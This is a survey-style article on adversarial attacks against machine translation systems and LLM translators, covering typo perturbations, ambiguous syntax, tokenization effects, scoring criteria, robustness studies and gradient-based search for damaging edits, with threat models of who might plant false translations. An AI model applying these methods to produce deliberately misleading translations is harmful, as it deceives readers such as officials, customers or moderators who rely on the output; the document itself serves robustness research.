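# Manipulating machine translation through misspellings and ambiguous syntax

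## How machine translation works and what counts as manipulating it

Machine translation is the use of software to convert text from one human language into another. Sometimes the output does not match the meaning of the source text, and a very small change to the source can be enough to cause this. For example, if a French menu lists "poison grillé" instead of "poisson grillé", French diners may notice the missing s but will still understand that the dish is grilled fish, while software that translates the words as written will output "grilled poison".

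On a menu this is an accident, but someone could also drop the letter on purpose. Researchers have terms for describing that case. The *source text* is what goes into the translator, and the *translation* is what comes out. A *perturbation* is a small change to the source text, such as a swapped letter or a replaced word. An *adversarial example* is a source text that someone has deliberately changed to make the translation wrong, while a human still reads the same meaning.

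A writer can also manipulate machine translation without misspellings, by using ambiguous syntax. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can mean that relatives who visit are boring or that going to visit them is. A French translator normally has to pick one meaning, and the software may pick the one the writer did not intend. This is *structural ambiguity*. In *lexical ambiguity*, a single word, such as "bank", has several meanings.

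### From letters to tokens

Most translation models take subword tokens as input, each of which is a word or a fragment of one. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the list of tokens, starts from single letters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used 30,000 such merges for the subword models they attacked.

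A simplified example shows how a typing error affects this process. Suppose the training text has produced only four merges, in this order: g + h, gh + t, i + ght, n + ight. Applied in turn, they combine the five letters of "night" into a single token. If someone types "nighr" instead, the first merge still applies, but the second requires a t, and the other two depend on the second. The word becomes four tokens (n, i, gh, r). If the typist swaps two letters and writes "nihgt", no merge applies and all five letters stay separate. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of merges, so some of the separate letters would combine into other fragments. But those fragments occurred in training mostly inside other words, so they give the model little evidence that the intended word was "night".

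The typo on the menu, however, produces "poison", which is itself a common French word and probably has its own token, so the tokenizer doesn't split it into pieces. One familiar token has replaced another, and only the surrounding words could reveal the mistake.

Older word-based models could not split unfamiliar words into fragments. Michel and colleagues also tested models of this kind, with a fixed list of 40,000 words. These models map every word outside the list to the same placeholder, and the software then patches the translation by copying a word from the source text.

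### Encoding and decoding

The model next replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (512 numbers per token in one of the models that Michel and colleagues used). The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". When a word is misspelt, its uninformative fragments affect the vectors of neighbouring words, but those neighbours also supply context that may be enough to compensate for the misspelling.

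The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. If $x$ is the source text and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the translation, the model assigns the whole translation the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software takes the most probable one or keeps a few candidates. Each chosen token affects the probabilities for the next, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. The basic procedure has no step for stopping at an unrecognized word, so it always produces some output, which often reads smoothly.

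Michel and colleagues give a severe example of misspellings disrupting a translation. Their French source text was "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", roughly "they reinvest it directly by starting more lawsuits". The model translated this as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", which is clumsy but complete. The researchers then doubled a letter in one word and swapped neighbouring letters in two others, giving "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". A French reader can still understand the sentence with little trouble, but the model's output was only "de plus.", which is two words of French. This was a small research model trained on about 220,000 sentence pairs, so the example gives little evidence of how often a commercial service would fail in the same way.

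### NMT models and LLM translators

The encoder-decoder design described above is the classic neural machine translation (NMT) model. Developers train it on pairs of sentences, and it only translates. An LLM translator is a large language model that is trained to continue text of all kinds and translates when prompted. It usually has no separate encoder, so the instruction, the source text and the growing translation form one sequence of tokens. Both kinds produce output step by step and use subword tokens, so a misspelling fragments a word in either.

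Many NMT models work sentence by sentence, whereas an LLM can often take in a whole document, which gives it more context for guessing what a damaged word was. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that LLM translators are particularly prone to answering in the wrong language or copying the source text.

That paper reports the 2025 round of the comparison that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs every year, and it gives a fairly clear answer on which kind leads. It covers 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, nearly all using LLMs. The organisers added 20 LLMs, three public translation services and one encoder-decoder model, NLLB. In 14 of the 16 language pairs that went to human judges, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. (The other two pairs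 used a related scheme that computes the score from the marked errors.)

Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machine systems for 14 of the 16 pairs. In four of those 14, only the human reference translation ranked above it. The other two pairs were English to Chinese, where a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter LLM called Algharb won, and English to Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 was the best machine system. NLLB's best score was 75.6 in Bhojpuri, where Gemini scored 94.9. In Icelandic, NLLB scored 24.1 and Gemini 77.6. NLLB has only 3.3 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so some of the gap must come from size and age, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

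The public translation services ranked in the middle or lower. The organisers anonymised them as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W, so readers cannot link the results to any company's product. Of the three, human judges scored only ONLINE-B, in six language pairs. Its best result was in Serbian, where it scored 90.6 against Gemini's 94.2. Even that may overstate its quality, because when one researcher annotated 40 of the Serbian documents again, ONLINE-B got 70.7 and Gemini 87.4. In Estonian, ONLINE-B scored 60.2 against Gemini's 78.8.

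WMT26, scheduled for 28–29 October 2026 in Budapest (WMT, 2026), has a different design. WMT planned to have human judges directly compare translations from all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and to include fewer proprietary models. The official findings paper is titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme page. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the same round automatically. Their results were similar to the 2025 ranking, with strong general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top for every language pair and small open models near the bottom. Human translations written from scratch came mid-table, far below machine translations that humans had corrected. They could not tell whether this reflected real quality or a bias in their scoring method,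 and left the question to the official evaluation. The 2025 ranking deserves more weight because people made it.

Machine translation systems that do well on ordinary text may do badly on altered text. Kocmi and colleagues report that even the best systems of 2025 struggled with misspelt and otherwise non-standard input.

### Who might manipulate whom

Three people are in a position to exploit this, and they work under different constraints.

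The writer of the source text has the most freedom, because they choose every word and can easily explain away a typo. They might want readers of the original to understand one thing and a foreign official, customer or content moderator who depends on the translation to understand another. But the original must still work for its intended readers.

Someone other than the author may alter the text before it reaches the translator, for instance by editing a web page, a subtitle file or a scanned document after conversion. The author and the reader of the translation are then both victims. The attacker has to keep the edit small because the author may reread the text.

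In another case, the person who runs the translator wants a false machine translation on record, such as a convenient rendering of a statement, a contract clause or a piece of evidence. This user can reword the source text until they get the output they want. Forging the translation outright would be simpler, so manipulating the source text is only worthwhile if somebody may later run the same text through the same service to check.

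An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their position. A *white-box* attack uses the model's internal parameters, which in practice means the attacker must be able to download the model. A *black-box* attack uses only the model's outputs, which are all that a customer of a commercial service gets. An attacker can get around this limit through *transfer*, in which an adversarial example built on one model also works on another. An *untargeted* attack aims only to make the translation worse, while a *targeted* attack aims for a particular wrong output. Most of the people above would need a targeted attack, since gibberish tends to arouse suspicion.

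Intent also determines which measurement is relevant. For accidental errors, it is average robustness, or how much quality drops across many ordinary typos. For deliberate manipulation, it is worst-case robustness, or how bad the translation gets under the most harmful change an attacker can find. A translation system can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A wrong translation alone doesn't show whether a careless typist or an attacker caused it.

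Tampering with training data is a different attack. The attacker plants bad sentence pairs in the text a model learns from, so that the model mistranslates certain phrases for everyone who uses it. This requires access to the data before training, and the remedy is to clean the data. The attacks covered here change only the source text and leave the model as its developers released it.

### How people score a translation

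Researchers use a score for translation quality to decide whether an attack worked. The oldest score still in wide use is BLEU. It counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalizes translations that are too short. BLEU takes little compute, but it is crude. If the reference is "The meeting is not on Friday" and the translation is "The meeting is on Friday", all five words of the translation match, and so do three of its four word pairs, although the meaning is reversed. A related score, chrF, compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending.

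COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation, and predicts the score a person would give. xCOMET also marks where the errors are. CometKiwi works without a reference, which makes it a tool for *quality estimation*. Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi by giving it the untranslated source text in place of a translation. The score was 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human references, so copying the source did not earn a high score.

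Automatic scores can misrepresent translation quality. One 2025 entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair but one, then fell behind several rivals in human evaluation. Its developers had used xCOMET as a training signal, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this inflated its automatic scores. For Egyptian Arabic, it had the best automatic rank but a human score of 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic there instead of the dialect, a mistake that quality estimation would probably overlook. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's paper on its own translation model, reports that xCOMET and a similar metric, MetricX, no longer track human judgement well, and Cohere used an LLM as judge instead. Much of the research on adversarial examples reports damage in BLEU or COMET points, and those figures are best treated as rough.

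### When an attack counts as successful

Michel and colleagues argue that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source text and destroy it in the translation. A drop in the score is not enough to show this, because the edit may have changed the source's meaning. In their example, if someone changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and the translation changes too, the translator is working correctly. They criticize earlier work for measuring only the translation side.

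They put this into a formula. Let $x$ be the original source text and $\hat{x}$ the perturbed one. Let $y$ be the reference translation, $y_M$ the model's translation of $x$, and $\hat{y}_M$ its translation of $\hat{x}$. Two similarity scores between 0 and 1 do the measuring: $s_{src}$ compares the two source texts, and $s_{tgt}$ compares a translation with the reference. Write $q$ for the score that $s_{tgt}$ gives the original translation $y_M$, and $\hat{q}$ for the score that it gives $\hat{y}_M$. The relative loss of translation quality is

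$$d_{tgt} = \frac{q - \hat{q}}{q}$$

with $d_{tgt} = 0$ if the perturbed text happens to score as well as the original or better. The loss is relative because some language pairs get higher scores than others to begin with, and an absolute drop would make attacks on the easy pairs look stronger. The attack succeeds if

$$S = s_{src}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt} > 1$$

Rearranged, this is $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$: the attack has destroyed more of the translation than of the source text.

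Suppose the perturbed source text has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and the translation score falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The relative loss is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so S = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is a success. If the score falls by the same amount but the source similarity is only 0.4, S = 0.9, which is a failure. In that case the attacker has mostly rewritten the sentence, so a different translation is expected.

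The rule also distinguishes between real attacks. Michel and colleagues compared letter swaps with unrestricted word substitutions, changing up to three words (or subword tokens) per sentence. For their French–English Transformer model (the standard type of NMT model) with subword tokens, unrestricted substitution damaged the translation more, with a relative loss of 0.25 against 0.18 for letter swaps. But it kept less of the source text, 0.73 against 0.88. The sums are 0.98 for substitution and 1.06 for letter swaps, so on average only the letter swaps count as a success.

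The formula's weak point is that it can be no better than the two similarity scores it uses. Michel and colleagues used chrF for both, after asking people to rate 900 pairs of French source texts and 1,200 pairs of English translations for similarity of meaning. chrF scores correlated with these ratings better than BLEU scores did (0.59 against 0.42 in French), but for letter swaps alone, chrF's correlation was only 0.38. In one of their examples, "C'était en Juillet 1969" with two misspelt words was translated as "This is. in 1969." The month is missing and the sentence is broken, yet chrF registered no loss, apparently because the reference also began with "This is".

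The formula can also miss small but serious errors. Say a perturbation removes a "not" from the translation and the score drops from 0.60 to 0.55. The relative loss is 0.08, and with a source similarity of 0.9 the sum is 0.98, so by the formula the attack has failed, even though the translation now states the opposite of the source text. Michel and colleagues designed the rule mainly for untargeted attacks. For targeted ones, they suggest replacing $s_{tgt}$ with a measure of whether the attacker's keyword appears in the translation. Detecting a reversed statement likewise needs its own measure. Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021), mentions one group that has since applied the framework to a task other than translation and another that used its scores as the reward in training a program to generate perturbations.

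### Why ambiguity needs a different test

The formula fails for ambiguous sentences because it can never count an unaltered sentence as a successful attack, however badly the translation misleads its reader. The attacker may not have to change an ambiguous sentence, since it already has two readings and the software may translate the one that suits the attacker. Then $\hat{x} = x$ and the source similarity is exactly 1. The two translations are also identical (assuming the software gives the same output for the same input), so the relative loss is 0. S therefore equals 1, but a successful attack requires S to exceed 1.

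Rewriting a clear sentence into an ambiguous one changes the source text, but the formula still has a problem because a single reference translation reflects only one reading. If the system's translation follows the other reading, the score drops, even when that reading is grammatical and a human translator might have chosen it too.

A workable test needs a reference translation for each reading, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and evidence, from the context or from asking people, of which reading the intended audience takes. If the audience takes the first reading, the translation $y_M$ is wrong when it is closer to $y_b$ than to $y_a$, that is, when $s_{tgt}(y_b, y_M) > s_{tgt}(y_a, y_M)$. The score must be sensitive to the difference in meaning, and BLEU often isn't, because the two references may share most of their words.

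When the context leaves both readings open, neither translation is an error. The software has to choose one, and the reader can't tell from the translation that there was a choice. The writer exploited this only if they knew which reading the software would choose and picked the wording for that reason. Similarity scores can't establish that, and a study of deliberate steering would have to show that a person can predict the software's choice and change it at will. This is considerably harder than showing that translation software sometimes chooses wrongly.

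## Experiments with random misspellings

The simplest way to test a translator against misspellings is to add random ones to source texts and measure how far translation quality falls. The researcher chooses the kind of error and the share of words to misspell, and a computer picks the words and letters. The researcher isn't trying to produce a particular wrong translation, so these experiments measure average robustness.

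### The 2017 experiments

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) is largely the source of the belief that neural translators can't cope with typos. Belinkov and Bisk tested three NMT models on TED talks translated from French, German and Czech into English. Nematus used subword tokens, char2char read and produced single letters, and charCNN built a vector for each word from its letters.

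Belinkov and Bisk tested natural and synthetic errors. They took the natural errors from Wikipedia edit histories and texts by language learners, compiled a list of words with their misspellings, and replaced every listed word in the test set with a misspelling, which affected 40 to 51% of the words. They made the synthetic errors with four rules: swapping two neighbouring letters inside each word, replacing a letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, shuffling the letters in the middle of each word, and shuffling all the letters in each word.

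All the models did badly. Translating from German, Nematus scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text, 10.7 with natural errors, 3.4 with swaps and 0.6 with keyboard errors. Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with natural errors, the only kind for which Belinkov and Bisk report its BLEU. The letter-based models did a little better than Nematus on the synthetic errors, but swaps still cut char2char's BLEU score by four-fifths, from 30.0 to 5.7. A model that works letter by letter has no subword tokens to break, so fragmented tokens can't be the whole explanation. These models had trained on clean text and had seen few typos to learn from.

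The experiments put a typo in nearly every word, which is too many to count as a small perturbation. A native German speaker could still correctly translate a paragraph of scrambled words on which the models failed (charCNN's version mentioned "a little bit of crude oil"), so the meaning was recoverable for a human. But any reader would notice that many typos, and it is hard to tell from the scores what one or two would do.

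### Newer models and the COMET-slope

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the experiment with newer systems and different amounts of misspelling. They compared OPUS, a family of small NMT models that each handle one language pair; NLLB, a multilingual NMT model; Tower, an LLM tuned for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested translation in both directions between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese.

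They used four types of error that occur in ordinary typing: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, doubling a letter, and hitting a neighbouring key. For each type, they misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET. They gave COMET the clean source text, so a translation lost points for departing from the intended meaning, even if it rendered the typo faithfully.

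To get one number per system, they fitted a straight line to the losses. If $p$ is the share of damaged words, then

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx \beta p$$

and $\beta$ is the *COMET-slope*. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean a more robust system. A slope of −71 means that the system would lose about 71 points if every word had a typo, and about 7.1 points if one word in ten did. For English to French with swapped letters, this gives:

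| System | Parameters | Clean COMET | COMET-slope | Predicted loss, one word in ten | Predicted COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | −71.0 | 7.1 | 80.6 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | 2.2 | 85.9 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | 1.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.8 | −4.5 | 0.4 | 88.4 |

The best and worst systems are 1.1 points apart on clean text. The predicted gap is 7.7 points when one word in ten has a typo, so a buyer who tests only on clean text would miss most of the difference.

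The figures for one word in ten are rough, however. A least-squares line through the origin has the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i p_i d_i}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in COMET at noise level $p_i$. Each level therefore counts in proportion to $p_i^2$. With ten evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 1, the denominator is 3.85, of which the lowest level contributes 0.01, or about 0.3%. The slope mostly describes heavily damaged text. If a system copes with a few typos and only collapses later, the table overstates its loss at one word in ten, and if quality drops early and then levels off, the table understates it.

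The kind of typo matters too. In English to French, doubled letters barely hurt the three larger systems (slopes between −1.3 and −3.6), but OPUS had a slope of −47. Wrong keys were the worst error for all four systems, with slopes from −8 for GPT-3.5 to −73 for OPUS. This is probably because doubling keeps every original letter in order, whereas a wrong key replaces a letter with a misleading one.

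GPT-3.5 was clearly weak in only one case, translating Korean into English with swapped letters. Its slope there was −20.9, close to NLLB's −22.9, while its slopes for the other seven directions were between −4 and −7. A system's robustness in European languages is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness in other languages.

### Size and tokenization

OPUS is at least 14 times smaller than the other systems whose size is public, and it is also the only one that isn't multilingual, so either difference might explain its results. To check, Peters and Martins added three more multilingual models to the English–French swap test. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB behaved much like the 3.3-billion one, but M2M-100, with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. The smallest NLLB, with 600 million parameters, fell in between. Neither size nor multilingual training is enough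 to explain the results, so the cause remains unknown. None of the open models in the study used techniques designed to make them robust, so the improvement was a side effect of something else. Training data is an obvious candidate, since text from the web contains many typos, but the experiment didn't vary it.

They also measured *tokenizer fertility*, the average number of subword tokens per word. A fertility of 1 would mean that every word is a single token. Typos raise fertility. Wrong-key errors in English text raised it from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Even dropping a letter, which makes the text shorter, increases the number of tokens.

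OPUS's token count grows the most, which fits its poor results. But NLLB and GPT-3.5 split each misspelled word into almost the same number of pieces, and NLLB's slope for these errors in English to French is three times as steep as GPT-3.5's, so GPT-3.5 must process the pieces better.

High fertility on clean text can even help. Tower's tokenizer cuts an average Korean word into 6.4 pieces, nearly letter by letter, so one wrong letter leaves many pieces intact. After a swap in every word, half of Tower's Korean token sequence still matched the clean one, compared with 28% for NLLB. But when translating from Korean to English, Tower did slightly better than NLLB with wrong keys (−23.8 against −26.4) and slightly worse with swaps (−26.2 against −22.9).

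### Fluent translations of damaged text

Peters and Martins roughly measured the fluency of English translations by how predictable they were to GPT-2, a small language model. As more letters were swapped in the French source texts, the quality of NLLB's and GPT-3.5's translations fell but their English stayed fluent, while OPUS's English became less fluent. The two newer systems therefore make fewer errors than OPUS, but their errors are harder to spot for a reader who sees only the translation.

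The extreme case is a *hallucination*, a translation that has little to do with the source text. A hallucination under perturbation occurs when a system translates the clean text sensibly but translates a slightly altered version in a drastically different way. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) collects such cases in English-to-Chinese translation by deleting each letter with a probability of 0.1, which damages about four in ten five-letter words, and keeping the sentences whose translation becomes unrecognizable. This yielded 623 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations. That number doesn't show how common hallucinations are, because the aim was to collect failures.

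*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports a very weak correlation, in every model tested, between the quality of the original translation and hallucination after a perturbation. A good translation of the clean text is therefore little help in predicting how a typo would affect the translation.

### Typos in real social media text

Typos that a program inserts may differ from the ones people make, so Peters and Martins also tested the models on a set of Reddit posts with professional translations. The ranking was the same as before. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET points, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3.

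However, typos probably explain less than half of the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5. Only about 2.2% of the English words in that set are misspelt. Based on the slopes for swapped letters, OPUS would lose 1.5 points at that rate and GPT-3.5 would lose 0.1, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 3.8-point gap. Another 1.1 points of the gap also exist on clean text. The rest presumably comes from slang, missing punctuation and other habits of Reddit users.

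Peters and Martins' second test separates the errors from the style. It uses tweets in English, German and Spanish that annotators had cleaned up by hand, so each tweet has a noisy and a clean version. There are no reference translations, so they scored the translations of both versions with CometKiwi, always against the clean source, and took the difference. About 7% of the words in the English tweets are non-standard. When these tweets were translated into German, OPUS lost 6.5 points, NLLB 2.7, Tower 1.7 and GPT-3.5 1.2.

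GPT-3.5 is still the most robust on the tweets, but its lead is smaller. With random swaps from English to German, OPUS's slope was 19 times as steep as GPT-3.5's, while on the tweets OPUS's loss was less than six times as large. The two scores are on different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that experiments with random swaps overstate how far newer systems have solved the problem, perhaps because tweets contain abbreviations and slang spellings that are harder to undo than swapped letters.

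### Multilingual typos in LLMs

Later work has tried to make artificial typos more realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a program that generates typos based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It adds typos to long words more often than short ones, does not change first letters or numbers, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. In English, people judged 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with typos that ignored the keyboard layout.

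One experiment tested 18 open LLMs with up to 13 billion parameters on text with typos in 10, 40 or 70% of the words. The five tasks were translation, two kinds of multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. More typos led to worse results in nearly every case, and arithmetic suffered more than sentence comparison.

The most useful translation results come from comparing sources of typos on one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. As the share of words with typos rose from 10% to 70%, its translation score fell from 35.4 to 29.7 with MulTypo and from 35.2 to 22.5 with real edits from Wikipedia. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with a different one, so part of the larger drop reflects a change in meaning rather than worse translation. At 10%, a rate closer to ordinary text, the source of the typos made almost no difference.

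Zhao and colleagues also found that LLMs translate more robustly from English than into it. Since the typos are in the source text, this means LLMs handle misspelled English better than misspelled Hindi or Georgian. In the earlier slopes for swapped letters, the two LLMs, Tower and GPT-3.5, also lost more when translating into English in all four language pairs. OPUS lost more when translating from English in all four pairs, and NLLB did in three. This may be because LLMs learn mostly from English text, including text with typos, while NMT models train on sentence pairs, which don't have this surplus of English.

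Languages with less training data or a less common script tended to fare worse. When 10% of words had typos, Gemma's average score dropped by 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French, but by 9.4% in Hindi and 10.6% in Bengali. It dropped by 11.9% in Russian, even though Russian training data is plentiful. These averages cover all the tasks, not only translation.

There is little direct evidence on translation from or into small languages. *Lius* (2026), a paper on an LLM for Kupang Malay, a creole spoken in Indonesia, gives a few examples with misspelt Indonesian words. The model correctly translated "emudian" as if it were spelt "kemudian" ("then"). The examples are hand-picked and have no scores, so they show only that such recovery is possible.

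Real misspellings have caused modest losses in performance on other language tasks. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine models on comparing sentences, recognising names and classifying requests, using spelling errors from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. The average loss per model was between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points.

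Findings differ on whether instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches an LLM to follow requests) helps. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models did better on clean text, but typos reduced their performance at least as much as that of untuned models. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that tuning made LLaMA, an early open LLM, hallucinate less when translating perturbed English text into Czech and Ukrainian. Both results may be right, because tuning could prevent the worst failures without reducing the average loss, and only the second result is specifically about translation.

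### Frontier models

The translation experiments with random typos tested nothing stronger than GPT-3.5 and open models of modest size, so the evidence for stronger models comes from reasoning tests. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put typos into 10% of the words in four sets of questions, ranging from reading comprehension to school arithmetic. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys and to 85.8% with swapped letters. GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 87.8% to 79.8% and 81.8%. The newer model lost slightly more accuracy to wrong keys and slightly less to swaps. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy with wrong keys was even lower, at 75.8%.

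A nine-point loss in accuracy isn't equivalent to a loss of nine COMET points, because a single misunderstood word can make an answer wrong, while a translation with one wrong word keeps most of its score. Zhu and colleagues found that the damage depended on whether the model could recover the lost information from the rest of the prompt, and that numbers accounted for most of the failures in arithmetic. If translation works the same way, names and amounts should be the most vulnerable parts of a source text, because they can rarely be inferred from context. Nobody has yet tested this on a frontier model with random typos, but the WMT organisers noted that the best systems of 2025 struggled with misspelt input, which suggests that the problem remains.

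### What happens inside the model

Zhu and colleagues also investigated why typos harm LLMs' performance so much. They measured how much attention goes to the fragments of misspelt words. In one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, these fragments received more than half of all attention when 30% of words had swapped letters. Filler words such as "um" also lengthen the prompt but are not split into fragments, and they hardly affected accuracy.

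Making the model ignore the fragments made things worse, since the model uses them to guess the intended word. The researchers then tried two repairs in Llama 3.1, separately and then together, on arithmetic questions where typos had lowered its score by 34 points. Restoring the clean token vectors recovered 56% of the loss. Restoring only the clean attention pattern added to the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. The test used 100 questions, so the margins of error are wide (41 to 103% for restoring both), and in the other three models the recovery from clean vectors alone was too uncertain to rely on.

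The evidence that fragmentation causes the errors is also incomplete. In a comparison on 500 questions, accuracy was 64.2% for prompts with wrong-key typos and 66.2% for equally long prompts with harmless extra words, a difference of ten questions. Accuracy was 68.2% for prompts with swapped letters, even though they were just as fragmented as those with wrong-key typos. A larger regression supports the link between fragmentation and wrong answers, but fragmentation isn't the only factor.

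NMT encoders seem to repair some errors. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) inserted one wrong article, preposition or noun number per sentence into speeches from the European Parliament. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors in each layer of the encoder to tell whether a word was wrong. The classifier got better through roughly the first half of the layers. Over the layers as a whole, the wrong word's vector also moved closer to the vector that the right word would have had. They also measured translation quality, and a single error lowered the COMET score by at least 0.66 points from English to Spanish, and by up to 1.36 for M2M-100.

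A wrong article is a real word in an ungrammatical place, which gives the encoder a grammatical error to detect. "Poison grillé" ("grilled poison", a misspelling of "poisson grillé", "grilled fish") is grammatical, so the only clue is that poison is an implausible dish. Neither random letter swaps nor wrong articles test this kind of error well, because the swaps mostly produce strings that aren't words and wrong articles break the grammar.

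### Errors in the instruction

When an LLM is asked to translate, typos can occur in the instruction as well as in the source text. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) misspelt only the instruction. They tested six LLMs on German to English, English to Chinese and Czech to Ukrainian, with 500 passages for each.

Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy or informal wording, but the choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors in it. The translations usually stayed much the same, and scores fell mainly because the models added comments, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language. Some models still produced valid translations when a human could not read the instruction, apparently because the language names and the source text were enough to reveal the task. Misspelling the instruction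 therefore looks like a poor method for a user who wants a false translation on record, since it mostly produces visibly odd output.

### Average damage and the worst case

Random noise gives a fair estimate of what careless typing costs, provided that the typos are realistic and the dose is close to that of ordinary text. To compare this with the worst case, let $L(x, \delta)$ be the loss in quality when someone makes the edit $\delta$ to the source text $x$. A random experiment estimates the mean of $L$ over all the edits that the program might make. An attacker is interested in

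$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x, \delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of edits that a reader would overlook.

A 20-word sentence with five letters per word allows 80 swaps of neighbouring letters. Suppose that 79 of them don't change the COMET score and one lowers it by 40 points because it turns a word into another word. The average loss is then 0.5 points, about what the slope predicts for GPT-3.5 with one typo in ten words. Someone who tries all 80 swaps will find the harmful one. With two swaps there are 3,160 combinations, and a random experiment typically tries only one or a few of them.

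Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared random and deliberately harmful token replacements, though for text prediction rather than translation. They replaced tokens at the same positions in the input of six small language models, using either random tokens or tokens that an optimisation method had picked to do the most harm. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's prediction error (its average negative log-likelihood) rose from 3.92 on clean text to 4.81 with random replacements and 5.38 with chosen ones. The chosen replacements thus raised the error about 1.6 times as much as the random ones, and they did more damage in all six models.

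This probably understates what an attacker can do, because the positions were still random and a real attacker would choose those as well. But Chan and colleagues didn't limit how much a replacement could change the meaning, so many of their edits wouldn't count as adversarial examples.

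## Experiments that search for the most damaging change

A person can try all 80 swaps of neighbouring letters in a 20-word sentence and keep the most damaging one. Replacing words allows far more changes: if a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million possible single replacements and 475 billion pairs. That is too many to translate, so researchers estimate how much damage each change would do and test only those with the highest estimates. The worst change they find sets a lower limit on the possible damage, because an untested change could be worse.

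### Estimating damage with gradients

Developers train a translation model by reducing its *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct translation a low probability. To do this they compute the *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. An attacker can compute the gradient for the source text instead, then change the text in the direction that raises the loss. This is a white-box method because the calculation uses the model's parameters.

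Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, applied this to single letters. They represented each letter as a row of zeros with a 1 in that letter's slot, so replacing the letter $a$ with $b$ moves the 1 to another slot. If $J$ is the loss, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradient's values in the two slots, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

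$$J(\hat{x}) - J(x) \approx g_b - g_a$$

Suppose the gradient at some position is 0.2 for the current letter, 0.9 for "r" and 0.1 for "t". Changing the letter to "r" should raise the loss by 0.7, and changing it to "t" should lower it by 0.1. Running the model once forward and once backward gives these values for every letter at every position. A 100-letter sentence with a 30-letter alphabet allows 2,900 single-letter replacements, and testing each one directly would take 2,900 runs.

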